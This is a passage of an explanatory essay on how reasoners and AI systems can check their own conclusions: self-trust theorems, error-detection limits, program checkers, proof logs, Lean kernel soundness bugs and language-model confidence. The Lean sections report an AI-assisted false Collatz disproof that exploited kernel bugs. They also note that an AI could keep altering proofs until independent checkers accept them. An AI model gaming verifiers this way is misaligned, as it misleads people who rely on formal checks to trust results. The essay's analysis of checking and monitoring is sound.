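Weaver's own solution gives the machine a second, weaker notion, "assertible". A sentence is assertible, roughly, if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. One rule lets the machine infer "A is assertible" from A. Weaver deliberately leaves out the reverse as a general principle, "if A is assertible, then A", because it would imply that all justifications are correct, including those that depend on the principle itself. The logic also drops the usual assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

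Weaver shows that any system S that includes PA can be extended in this way, and that the extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that the statement of its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that "A is assertible" permits the machine to do whatever A permits. If M and its assistant both use the extended system, M can derive that A is assertible from a report that the assistant has proved A, and can then act without rereading the proof. The rule also handles "either A is true, or S proves A", because A is assertible in both cases.

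Whether this trust is justified depends on S. If S is sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But if S is the theory T, with its false axiom that PA is inconsistent, then, as Weaver notes, the extended system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Every statement follows from "0 = 1", so every statement becomes assertible, and M may do anything. The extended system's proof that its theorems are assertible works the same way whether it starts from PA or from T, so M can't use that proof to find out whether its own axioms are true.

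### Machines that know which program they are

Self-trust can also fail for a machine that makes no mistakes. William Reinhardt published a theorem to this effect in 1986, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) gives a short proof. A "knowing machine" here is a program that lists statements without end and counts as knowing whatever it lists. Alexander assumes that the machine knows basic logic and the axioms of PA, that it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and that everything it knows is true.

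We might also want such a machine to know that everything it knows is true, and to know which program it is, for example number e in some numbering of all programs. Alexander proves that a machine can know either of these but not both.

The argument uses a sentence G, which amounts to "Program e never lists this sentence". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. Suppose the machine is program e and knows both things about itself.

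1. If G were false, program e would list G. The machine is program e, so it would know G, and everything it knows is true. G would then be true after all. So G is true.
2. Step 1 uses only logic, arithmetic, the fact that the machine knows only truths and the fact that it is program e. The machine knows all of this, so it also knows G.
3. To know G is to list it. So program e lists G, which makes G false.

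A machine that doesn't know its program number can't infer "program e lists G" from "I know G", so the contradiction doesn't arise. It can trust everything it describes as "what I know", as long as it can't identify this with the output of a particular program. The medical program with no record of its conclusion in case 17 was in a similar position.

Someone outside the machine can still prove that it is reliable. Alexander constructs a machine that knows its own program number, then proves that everything the machine knows is true, which the machine itself cannot know. The theorem also concerns certainty, and it assumes a machine that never errs and draws every logical consequence of what it knows. No real computer does this, and the theorem doesn't prevent a real one from having good evidence that it is right 99.9% of the time.

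### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

The theorems discussed so far limit what a reasoner can prove about itself. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) ask whether any program, inside or outside the reasoner, could detect the reasoner's wrong answers. In their main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose how long to give each treatment so that the total time is as short as possible. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If both rates are 1/2, any way of dividing two seconds between the treatments is correct.

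The problem is hard because the AI receives each rate as a short computer program that calculates it to any requested precision. Many different programs calculate the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… are two ways to write the same number, and the researchers treat these programs as equivalent descriptions of one problem. They say an AI reasons consistently if it always responds and, whenever it gets one description of a problem right, also gets every equivalent description right.

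Suppose both programs have produced 0.5000 so far. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at the thousandth digit, in which case only the faster treatment should be used. The AI can also read both programs' code, but there is no general method for determining from code whether two programs calculate the same number. The paradox has five parts, which are easiest to follow in a simplified version where the rates are either both exactly 1/2 or very slightly different.

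**Part I (an AI that never errs exists).** Suppose each problem has one fixed description. The AI can store the description of the equal-rates problem with the answer "one second each". For any other description, it reads digits until a difference appears and then chooses the faster treatment. Given a new description of the equal-rates problem, it reads digits forever, but it doesn't give a wrong answer.

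**Part II shows that an AI that must answer every description errs infinitely often**, however much memory or time it has. Suppose the programs for the two rates contain a copy of the AI. They give both rates as 1/2 while the copy works on this same question. Once the copy answers, they change a later digit to make the answer wrong. If the answer gives the first treatment at least as much time as the second, they make the second slightly faster, and otherwise they make the first slightly faster. If the copy never answers, the rates really are equal, and the AI has failed to answer a proper question. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that, in the programming language MATLAB, such a question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program.

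**Under Part III, detecting the errors is strictly harder than solving the problems.** Any checker that always gives a verdict on the AI's answers will be wrong infinitely often, even if it receives a correct solution to every problem. Comparing the answer with that solution isn't enough, because a problem may have several correct solutions. In the paper's example, someone who asks for a prime number and is told that 7 is correct can't conclude that 11 is wrong. In the dosage problem, suppose that the AI answers "one second each" and the checker receives the correct solution "two seconds of the second treatment". If the rates are equal, both are right, but if the second treatment is faster by one part in a trillion, the AI is wrong. The checker has to determine whether the rates are exactly equal, and a correct solution doesn't reveal this.

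Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a checker flips coins and, on each question in some set, has more than a 50% chance of giving the right verdict. A program could then work through the possible sequences of coin flips, adding up the probability of each verdict, until one verdict's total passed 50%. That verdict would always be right, so the program would be a perfect checker for the set. No perfect checker exists for the whole collection, so no such coin-flipping checker does either.

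Bastounis and colleagues' theorem rules out a checker that beats a coin flip on every question, including questions built from the AI's own code. It allows a checker that catches 95% of the errors in the dosage problems a hospital actually meets. Their inference that an AI cannot be "almost sure" that it is right is therefore too strong if it refers to ordinary use.

Part IV of the paradox is that, for at least one description, an AI can give a correct answer that nobody can prove correct from the axioms of ZFC. Gödel's theorem gives a simple example. Suppose one rate is 1/2, and the program for the other also gives 1/2 unless it finds a contradiction in ZFC, in which case it changes a later digit. "One second each" is then correct if and only if ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove. Part IV needs the extra assumption that whenever ZFC proves that a program will stop, the program does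 stop. Without this assumption, ZFC might, like the theory T, wrongly prove that it is inconsistent, and therefore that the answer is incorrect.

In Part V, an AI that may say "I don't know" can avoid all errors. It receives a time limit along with the question. In the simplified version, it reads digits until the time runs out. If a difference appears, it names the faster treatment and can prove that it is right. Otherwise it says "I don't know". Given enough time, it will solve every problem that has a single solution. Only one problem in the collection has more than one solution. In the simplified version, this is the problem with equal rates, and the AI will answer "I don't know" however long the limit.

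The time limit is essential because no program can determine, for every description, whether to keep trying or give up for good. The AI can tell when it has found an answer, but it can't always tell that it never will. "I don't know" can therefore mean either that the AI needs more time or that it would never find an answer.

### How far the paradox reaches

The paradox applies only to reasoners that accept numbers as arbitrary programs and have to answer. A hospital system that accepts doses to three decimal places can compare them directly. Bastounis and colleagues reply that an AI with human-level abilities could not refuse long questions, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string such as 00…01 whatever its length. But this example shows only that people can handle some very long questions. As the researchers emphasise, a person would also have to say "I don't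 know" when comparing two rates that agree in every digit so far.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, uses the theorem to argue that AI benchmarks should reward models for declining to answer. Ravikumar does not claim that today's language models reason consistently in the required sense, and so does not apply the theorem to them directly. Ravikumar also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from the practical kind, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Such a model can still be confident and wrong, whereas the AI of Part V never gives a wrong answer.

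"Infinitely often" is also easy to misread as "often". Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. A system that fails on every question longer than 100 characters fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that any given question is one of them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a million trillion trillion.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this point about a different theorem, which states that under some standards of truth every language model must err on infinitely many inputs. They prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of an error can still be made as small as we like. They conclude that when a real model fails, we should blame its data or its training method, not the theorem.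 Collecting enough data may be impractical, however, because the proof assumes nothing about how one truth relates to another, so a model might have to see nearly every likely question in advance. A small average risk is also less reassuring if someone is looking for questions the system gets wrong.

### Learning to detect errors from examples

A detector might do better if it could learn what true statements look like. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study this as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector doesn't know which world is actual. It receives the actual world's true statements one at a time, in any order and perhaps with repeats, and each eventually appears. It can check whether a given statement is true in a given world and whether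 the language model under test would produce it. After each statement it receives, the detector guesses whether any of the model's possible outputs is false. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers. The true statements in world 2 are the multiples of 2, those in world 3 are the multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose world 2 is the actual world. A model that produces the multiples of 4 makes no errors, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 makes errors such as 3 and 9. The detector has to tell these models apart after seeing only even numbers.

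The detector can do so here. Each world is named after its smallest number, so once 2 has appeared, the detector's best guess is world 2, and no later example will change it. It can then go through the model's outputs until it reaches 3. This collection of worlds meets the condition for detection in Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, although they cite it as one for which no detector exists.

By that theorem, a detector can succeed if and only if some method could, in the long run, identify the actual world from true examples. In one half of the proof, as in the example, the detector identifies the world and then checks the model against it. The other half uses a detector to identify the world. We can discard any world that lacks a statement we have already seen. This leaves some worlds that are too large, such as world 1, which contains every whole number and so fits any examples. If we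 treat the contents of each remaining world as the output of a language model, the detector will eventually flag those that are too large. In the end, the first world on the list that passes both tests will be the actual one or an identical copy.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of worlds allow identification, and many simple ones do not. Suppose that every statement has the form "The lamp was still lit after n hours". Either the lamp burns for ever and all these statements are true, or it goes out at some point and only those up to that hour are true. The model asserts the statement for every n. Someone who chooses the examples can defeat any detector:

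1. They show longer and longer times until the detector decides that the model makes no errors. It must do so at some point, because the lamp may burn for ever.
2. They then repeat old examples until it decides that the model does err. It must do this too, because the lamp may have gone out after the longest time shown.
3. They go back to longer times, and so on without end.

Every statement eventually appears, so the lamp does stay lit forever and the model is right, but the detector's output never stops changing.

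If the lamp did go out, one false example would be enough to reveal the model's error. The detector would be given the statement "The lamp was still lit after 500 hours", labelled "false", and would find that the model produces it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that when the detector has labelled examples of both true and false statements, detection is possible for every collection of worlds that can be put in a list. The detector reports an error as soon as the model produces a statement labelled "false", and reports none until then.

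The researchers see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. But the game guarantees that every statement, including each of the model's false ones, will eventually arrive with a correct label, so the detector can rely on this outside feedback instead of an internal error signal. A probe has to judge new answers that nobody has labelled, and the theorem doesn't show that it can.

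Both theorems also concern whether a model ever errs, not whether a particular answer is wrong. A model with one false output among a billion counts as erring. The detector with labels can confirm that a model errs by finding an error, but it can never confirm that the model makes none. Even after a year without a reported error, the label that would expose one may not have arrived yet.

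## Checking a conclusion by a different route

No program can check every answer to the dosage problem, where each number is given as an arbitrary piece of code. Most everyday calculations are easier to check. If a program reports that 7,919 × 7,907 = 62,615,532, we can reject the answer without doing the multiplication, because 9 × 7 = 63, so the product must end in 3. This check doesn't give us the right answer, and a wrong answer ending in 3 would pass it. Computer scientists have designed much stronger checks of the same kind.

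### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, which they first published in 1989. Their checker receives a program and one input. It may run the program on that input and on others, and it may flip coins. It has to meet two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts its answer.
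- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker almost certainly reports a fault.

"Almost certainly" means that the user can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as they like. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict.

A checker could try to meet these conditions by solving the problem again, but it might then repeat the program's mistake. Blum and Kannan therefore require that the checker's running time, excluding the time it spends running the program, grow more slowly with the size of the input than the program's does. A checker this fast doesn't have time to solve the problem the way the program does, so it has to do something different.

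One example is a program that compares networks of points and lines. Two networks count as the same if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose the program reports that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and runs the program to compare the result with G. If G and H really are different, a correct program will answer "same" whenever the coin chose G and "different" whenever it chose H. If they are the same, a shuffled G looks just like a shuffled H, so the program's answer can't depend on the coin and will fail to match it half the time. The checker can therefore catch the error without being able to compare networks itself.

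If a system contains both a program and its checker, the checker's fault report is an internal error signal, because nobody has supplied the right answer.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose a program claims that the product of A and B is C. The test picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, and compares two results:

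A × (B × r) and C × r

If C is the correct product of matrices A and B, multiplying any list of numbers by B and then by A gives the same result as multiplying it by C. For matrices with n rows and n columns, each of these three steps takes n² multiplications, so checking one list takes about 3n². With 1,000 rows, checking 20 lists takes about 60 million multiplications, while recomputing the product the standard way takes a billion.

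For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns (19, 22) and (43, 51). There are four possible lists r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
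| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The wrong product passes with two of the four lists, so one round misses the error with probability 1/2. No wrong product can do better than this:

1. Let D be the correct product minus C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that is not zero.
2. C passes only if every number in D × r is zero. In the row that contains d, this number is a sum, and one random digit of r decides whether d is part of it.
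3. Fix all the other digits. The sum with d differs from the sum without d, so at most one of the two can be zero.
4. At least one value of that digit therefore exposes the error, and each value has probability 1/2.

Each round uses fresh random digits, so the rounds are independent and we can multiply their probabilities. A wrong product survives 20 rounds with probability at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

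or less than one in a million. This holds for every wrong product, however the error arose, provided the program can't predict the digits. If the program gets one product in 1,000 wrong, the chance that a product is wrong after passing 20 rounds is about one in a billion.

The test assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding could make the two results differ slightly even for a good product.

### Certifying algorithms

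A program can also make checking easier by returning evidence with its answer. Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and others developed this approach, known as certifying algorithms, partly because of a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. LEDA included a test for whether a network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. In the early 1990s the developers received a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that LEDA had classified as non-planar. The drawing was easy to check, but LEDA had returned only "no", without any evidence that users could examine.

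The developers then wrote a version that supports both answers. If it says "planar", it also lists the order in which the lines leave each point. A checker uses this order to trace the outline of each region of the drawing, and counts the regions. For a connected network, the order belongs to a drawing without crossings exactly if

points − lines + regions = 2

where the area outside the drawing counts as a region. Four points that are all joined to one another have six lines and, in a good drawing, four regions, and 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. A faulty order for the same network might produce only two regions. The total would then be 0, and the checker would reject it.

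If the program outputs "non-planar", it also outputs a part of the network that can't be drawn flat without lines crossing. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar network contains either five points all joined to one another or three points each joined to the same three others, though the joining lines may pass through further points. The checker only has to confirm that one of these patterns is there.

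A wrong answer has no valid evidence, so a correct checker will reject it even if the program that produced it is badly broken. The checker will also reject a right answer if the program gives faulty evidence for it, which is a false alarm.

### Why "unsatisfiable" is harder to check

For some problems, one answer is much easier to support than the other. A SAT solver receives a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and determines whether some choice of values meets them all. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs, among other things. Here are four conditions on two variables:

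- a or b
- a or not-b
- not-a or b
- not-a or not-b

Setting both variables to true meets the first three conditions, as anyone can confirm by reading down the list. We can therefore check the answer "satisfiable" ourselves, as long as the solver prints the values it found. All four conditions together are unsatisfiable, but no single choice of values can show that. With two variables we could try all four combinations, but 300 variables have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

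Solvers therefore write a proof log, in which each line is a new condition that follows from the earlier ones. To check a line, a program assumes the line is false and follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For the four conditions above, the log's first line would be "a". If a were false, "a or b" would require b to be true, and "a or not-b" would require b to be false, so a must be true. The last two conditions then require b to be both true and false, which completes the proof.

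Such logs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to test whether we can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. A list of 7,824 colours proves that this is possible up to 7,824, but the proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. Better solvers can shorten some logs, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that certain unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long proofs in resolution, a basic rule of inference.

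A log also protects against faults outside the solver's own code. A bug in a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, once made the solver MiniSat return "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable problem. A checker built with a different compiler could have rejected the false proof.

### The kernel of a proof assistant

Proof assistants extend the idea to mathematics in general. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In 2026 Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The proof is 13 million lines long, so no one will read all of it.

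Lean's proof-writing tools pass each finished proof to a small program called the kernel, which checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic, so readers don't have to trust the AI or most of Lean itself. The check requires no information about whether the theorem is true or how anyone found the proof. *HOL Light*, a set of slides about another proof assistant, says this design makes a prover much more reliable because its correctness depends only on a small amount of code.

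*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two ways to use a proof assistant's kernel. In one, the kernel carries out each step and the system keeps only the resulting theorem. This saves memory, but a sceptic has to trust the kernel. In the other, the system stores the complete proof so that a separate program can check it later. Lean stores its proofs, and Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels and invites anyone to build and submit another.

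A fault in a kernel is serious if it lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that stands for a contradiction, because any statement can then be proved. Programmers call such a fault a soundness bug.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has found an exception, despite extensive computer searches.

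On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It did not use "sorry", the keyword that lets Lean users leave a step unproved. The Lean kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

The disproof was invalid. A week later, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) how it had passed both programs. Lean's kernel discarded some parts of a certain kind of definition before checking them, so it could accept a definition with a malformed part. Nanoda checked those parts, but the version in use omitted an unrelated check. According to de Moura, the disproof "was built so that" this version of nanoda would accept the part that Lean's kernel never checked.

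How the proof came to exploit both faults is less clear. Jeremy Chen reported the fault in nanoda, and its developers fixed it, about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

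On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any theorem, even under comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

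### What revealed the error

The kernel reports an error when it finds a step that breaks a rule, but it reported none here because its code lacked the relevant check. The absence of an error showed only that the proof had passed the checks in the code, which is normally strong evidence that a theorem follows from the axioms.

The surprising disproof of the Collatz conjecture didn't prove that anything was wrong either, because nobody had proved the conjecture and the disproof could have been right. Gopinathan's proof of False did show that there was an error. Carneiro had noted ten years earlier, in *Talk on Formal Verification* (2016), that people usually demonstrate a bug in a prover by proving a contradiction.

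But the kernel accepted the proof of False, just as it had accepted the disproof. A person had to decide to look for a contradiction and then recognise what it meant. If Kumar had used the same bug to "prove" a true but unproved conjecture, the theorem would not have conflicted with anything, and readers would have had less reason to look for a fault.

### A smaller kernel or more kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the case than de Moura did. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that systems such as Lean put too much into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in support for complicated kinds of data, and the bug was in that support. In Isabelle, developers construct the same kinds of data from a few simple principles outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction can't make the kernel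 accept a false theorem.

Paulson is also sceptical of storing proofs for a second program to check. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He writes that he isn't aware "of a single instance" in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura calls the fault a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He sees the stored proofs as one of Lean's main advantages because they let a kernel check a proof separately from the program that produced it. He thinks the case even supports independent checking, since the false disproof needed two bugs in two programs. He adds that users must keep both programs up to date.

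Later evidence supports de Moura's view that second checkers catch mistakes. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes at least one of them as a soundness bug that would have affected users of comparator. But Selsam was looking for mistakes, so these results don't show how often nanoda would catch a false proof that nobody suspected.

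Paulson's point about size still holds. A simple kernel has fewer places for bugs, whether or not a second program checks its results.

### Faults that several checkers miss

On 21 August Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, and this time nanoda also accepted the false proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the kernel sometimes has to determine whether an expression is a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. In some cases where it couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as not being a proposition instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a safeguard. The developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have this bug.

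Lean4lean had been vulnerable in the Collatz case because its author adapted the relevant part from the official kernel and copied the mistake. A second program adds less protection if it shares code or ideas with the first. This problem also affects voting computers and panels of language models.

The same release fixed a bug in which the kernel's result when testing whether two expressions were equal could depend on which checks it had run before. OpenAI's models found the bug, and an OpenAI agent built two false proofs that exploited it, both of which Nanoda rejected.

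The problem also affected Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean that was called Coq until 2025. Researchers working with AI found seven proofs of False in it. Paulson traces several earlier soundness bugs in Rocq to features its developers had put in the kernel.

Some faults lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The company found the fault responsible, in a function that cuts up text, while testing an AI model on code review. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and that list exposed the false proof. Tests of verified Lean code reported on the blog kirancodes likewise found faults only in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One of these faults let a specially made 156-byte ZIP file trigger a memory error.

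### How much the bugs matter

Defenders of proof assistants can reply that soundness bugs are rare and quickly repaired. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its release history. In a 2016 message that Carneiro quotes, Paulson wrote that he knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. The Collatz bug was also hard to trigger by accident, because someone had to bypass the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions, which would have caught the malformed one.

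This is good evidence about honest mistakes, but the record depends partly on how hard people had been looking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an AI model. The developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof. From then until 21 August, Lean's release notes describe at least eight faults that someone could have used to make Lean accept a false proof. Most of these bugs were probably there before anyone had tools good enough to find them.

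Independent checkers help most against accidental mistakes. If two checkers each accept one false proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, only one false proof in a million will pass both. But if an AI system keeps changing a proof until both accept it, it is searching for those rare cases. De Moura therefore insists that the kernel be able to reject bad input by itself, whatever program produced it.

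De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and that one command runs them all on the same proof. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

The consistency proof rules out a class of programming mistakes in con-leche, but it assumes that a form of set theory is consistent, as Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect, and depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. It also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both versions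 in the same way.

De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even with a perfect kernel, users can draw the wrong conclusion if the theorem it checked is not the one they had in mind. The error is then in the specification, not the kernel.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and perhaps discover the mistake.

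A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from the Goldbach conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, it gives 0 instead of a negative number. Karazoupis replaced "the sum of the primes equals the target" with a condition that uses this subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then qualify for a target of 20, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

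All six kernels that Karazoupis ran correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true, so adding a seventh would have made no difference. Testing the statement on 20 exposed the problem, because 3 + 3 is not 20. Of the 999,998 even targets that Karazoupis tested, the pair added up to only one, 6.

Real projects have gaps of this kind even when nobody intends to deceive. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw checked code with the paper could easily assume it covered the main result.

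Even an expert may struggle to tell whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who has carefully checked all the important ones. Xena considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made such a difficult theorem false, and so impossible to prove. This reasoning is sensible here, but it would have failed for Karazoupis's version of Goldbach, where a wrong definition made the theorem trivial.

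The formal proof may also differ from the written one it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. An AI translating a written proof into Lean only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so it can repair or replace a faulty step. The formal theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument, and a mathematician who learns the method from the written proof may learn a mistake.

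A theorem about a machine that acts in the world also has to match physical facts. Paulson warned in 2022 that this match is always inexact, and that proofs mean nothing if the definitions behind them are wrong. Engineers could prove in Lean that a flight computer always correctly divides the fuel reading by the rate of use, and every kernel would accept the proof. But if the theorem defines "fuel" as whatever the gauge shows, it remains true even when the gauge is stuck and the reading is wrong.

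## What a language model's confidence measures

A proof assistant can check a theorem because someone has written its statement in a form that a kernel can process. Most questions people ask language models have no such form, so a kernel can't reject a wrong answer. Developers often use the model's confidence instead, and treat low confidence as a warning. They can get it from the probabilities of the model's tokens, from the agreement among repeated answers, or by asking the model for a number. These methods can give different results for the same answer.

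### Token probabilities

The method that takes the least extra computation is to read the probabilities the model already computes as it writes. In the example from the first section, this gives 0.6 for "Sydney". Not every provider returns these numbers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) queried five open models through a cloud service for *Wrong with Confidence*, and the token probability fields were empty every time.

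A token probability depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "Sydney" with probability 0.4, "Canberra" with probability 0.3, and "It's Canberra" with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "Sydney" because it is the most likely opening, even though the model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.6.

### Agreement among samples

A developer can also ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling, and compare the answers. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At most one of these could be right, and all three were wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn.

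Dates in a fixed format are easy to compare, but sentences are harder. Semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning before comparing them:

1. The model answers the question several times, say ten.
2. Another program judges whether each answer implies the other. If two answers imply each other, they go into the same group.
3. The developer calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on.

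Entropy is 0 if all the answers are in one group, and it rises as they spread out. Six answers that mean Sydney and four that mean Canberra have an entropy of about 0.67. If ten differently worded answers all mean Sydney, the entropy of the exact wordings is ln 10, or about 2.3, but the semantic entropy is 0 because grouping by meaning removes the effect of wording. A semantic entropy of 0 indicates no doubt, even though Sydney is the wrong answer.

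### Stated confidence

Finally, a developer can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates "90%" token by token, the same way it generates an answer such as "Sydney". The number therefore depends on the wording of the request, how people express certainty in the training text, and what the developers rewarded in later training. It may not match the model's token probabilities or the agreement among its answers.

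Most users never ask for a percentage and see only phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Sadi and colleagues tested how informative these phrases are. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that lacked a key detail. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and in the incomplete version they replaced his name with "this chief". The models requested the missing detail or declined to answer for about 34% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

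Across both forms, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one, but hedging detected errors only slightly better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing). The models may have hedged less because they were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely".

These measures describe what the model would write and how strongly it favours one answer over others. An error is a mismatch between the answer and the world, so low confidence is an internal error signal only if wrong answers tend, in practice, to have lower confidence than right ones.

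### Output consistency and accuracy

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, because the model's probabilities for the options can be read directly. Output consistency measures how strongly these probabilities concentrate on a single option:

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

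Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, one of which is right. The entropy is

H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168

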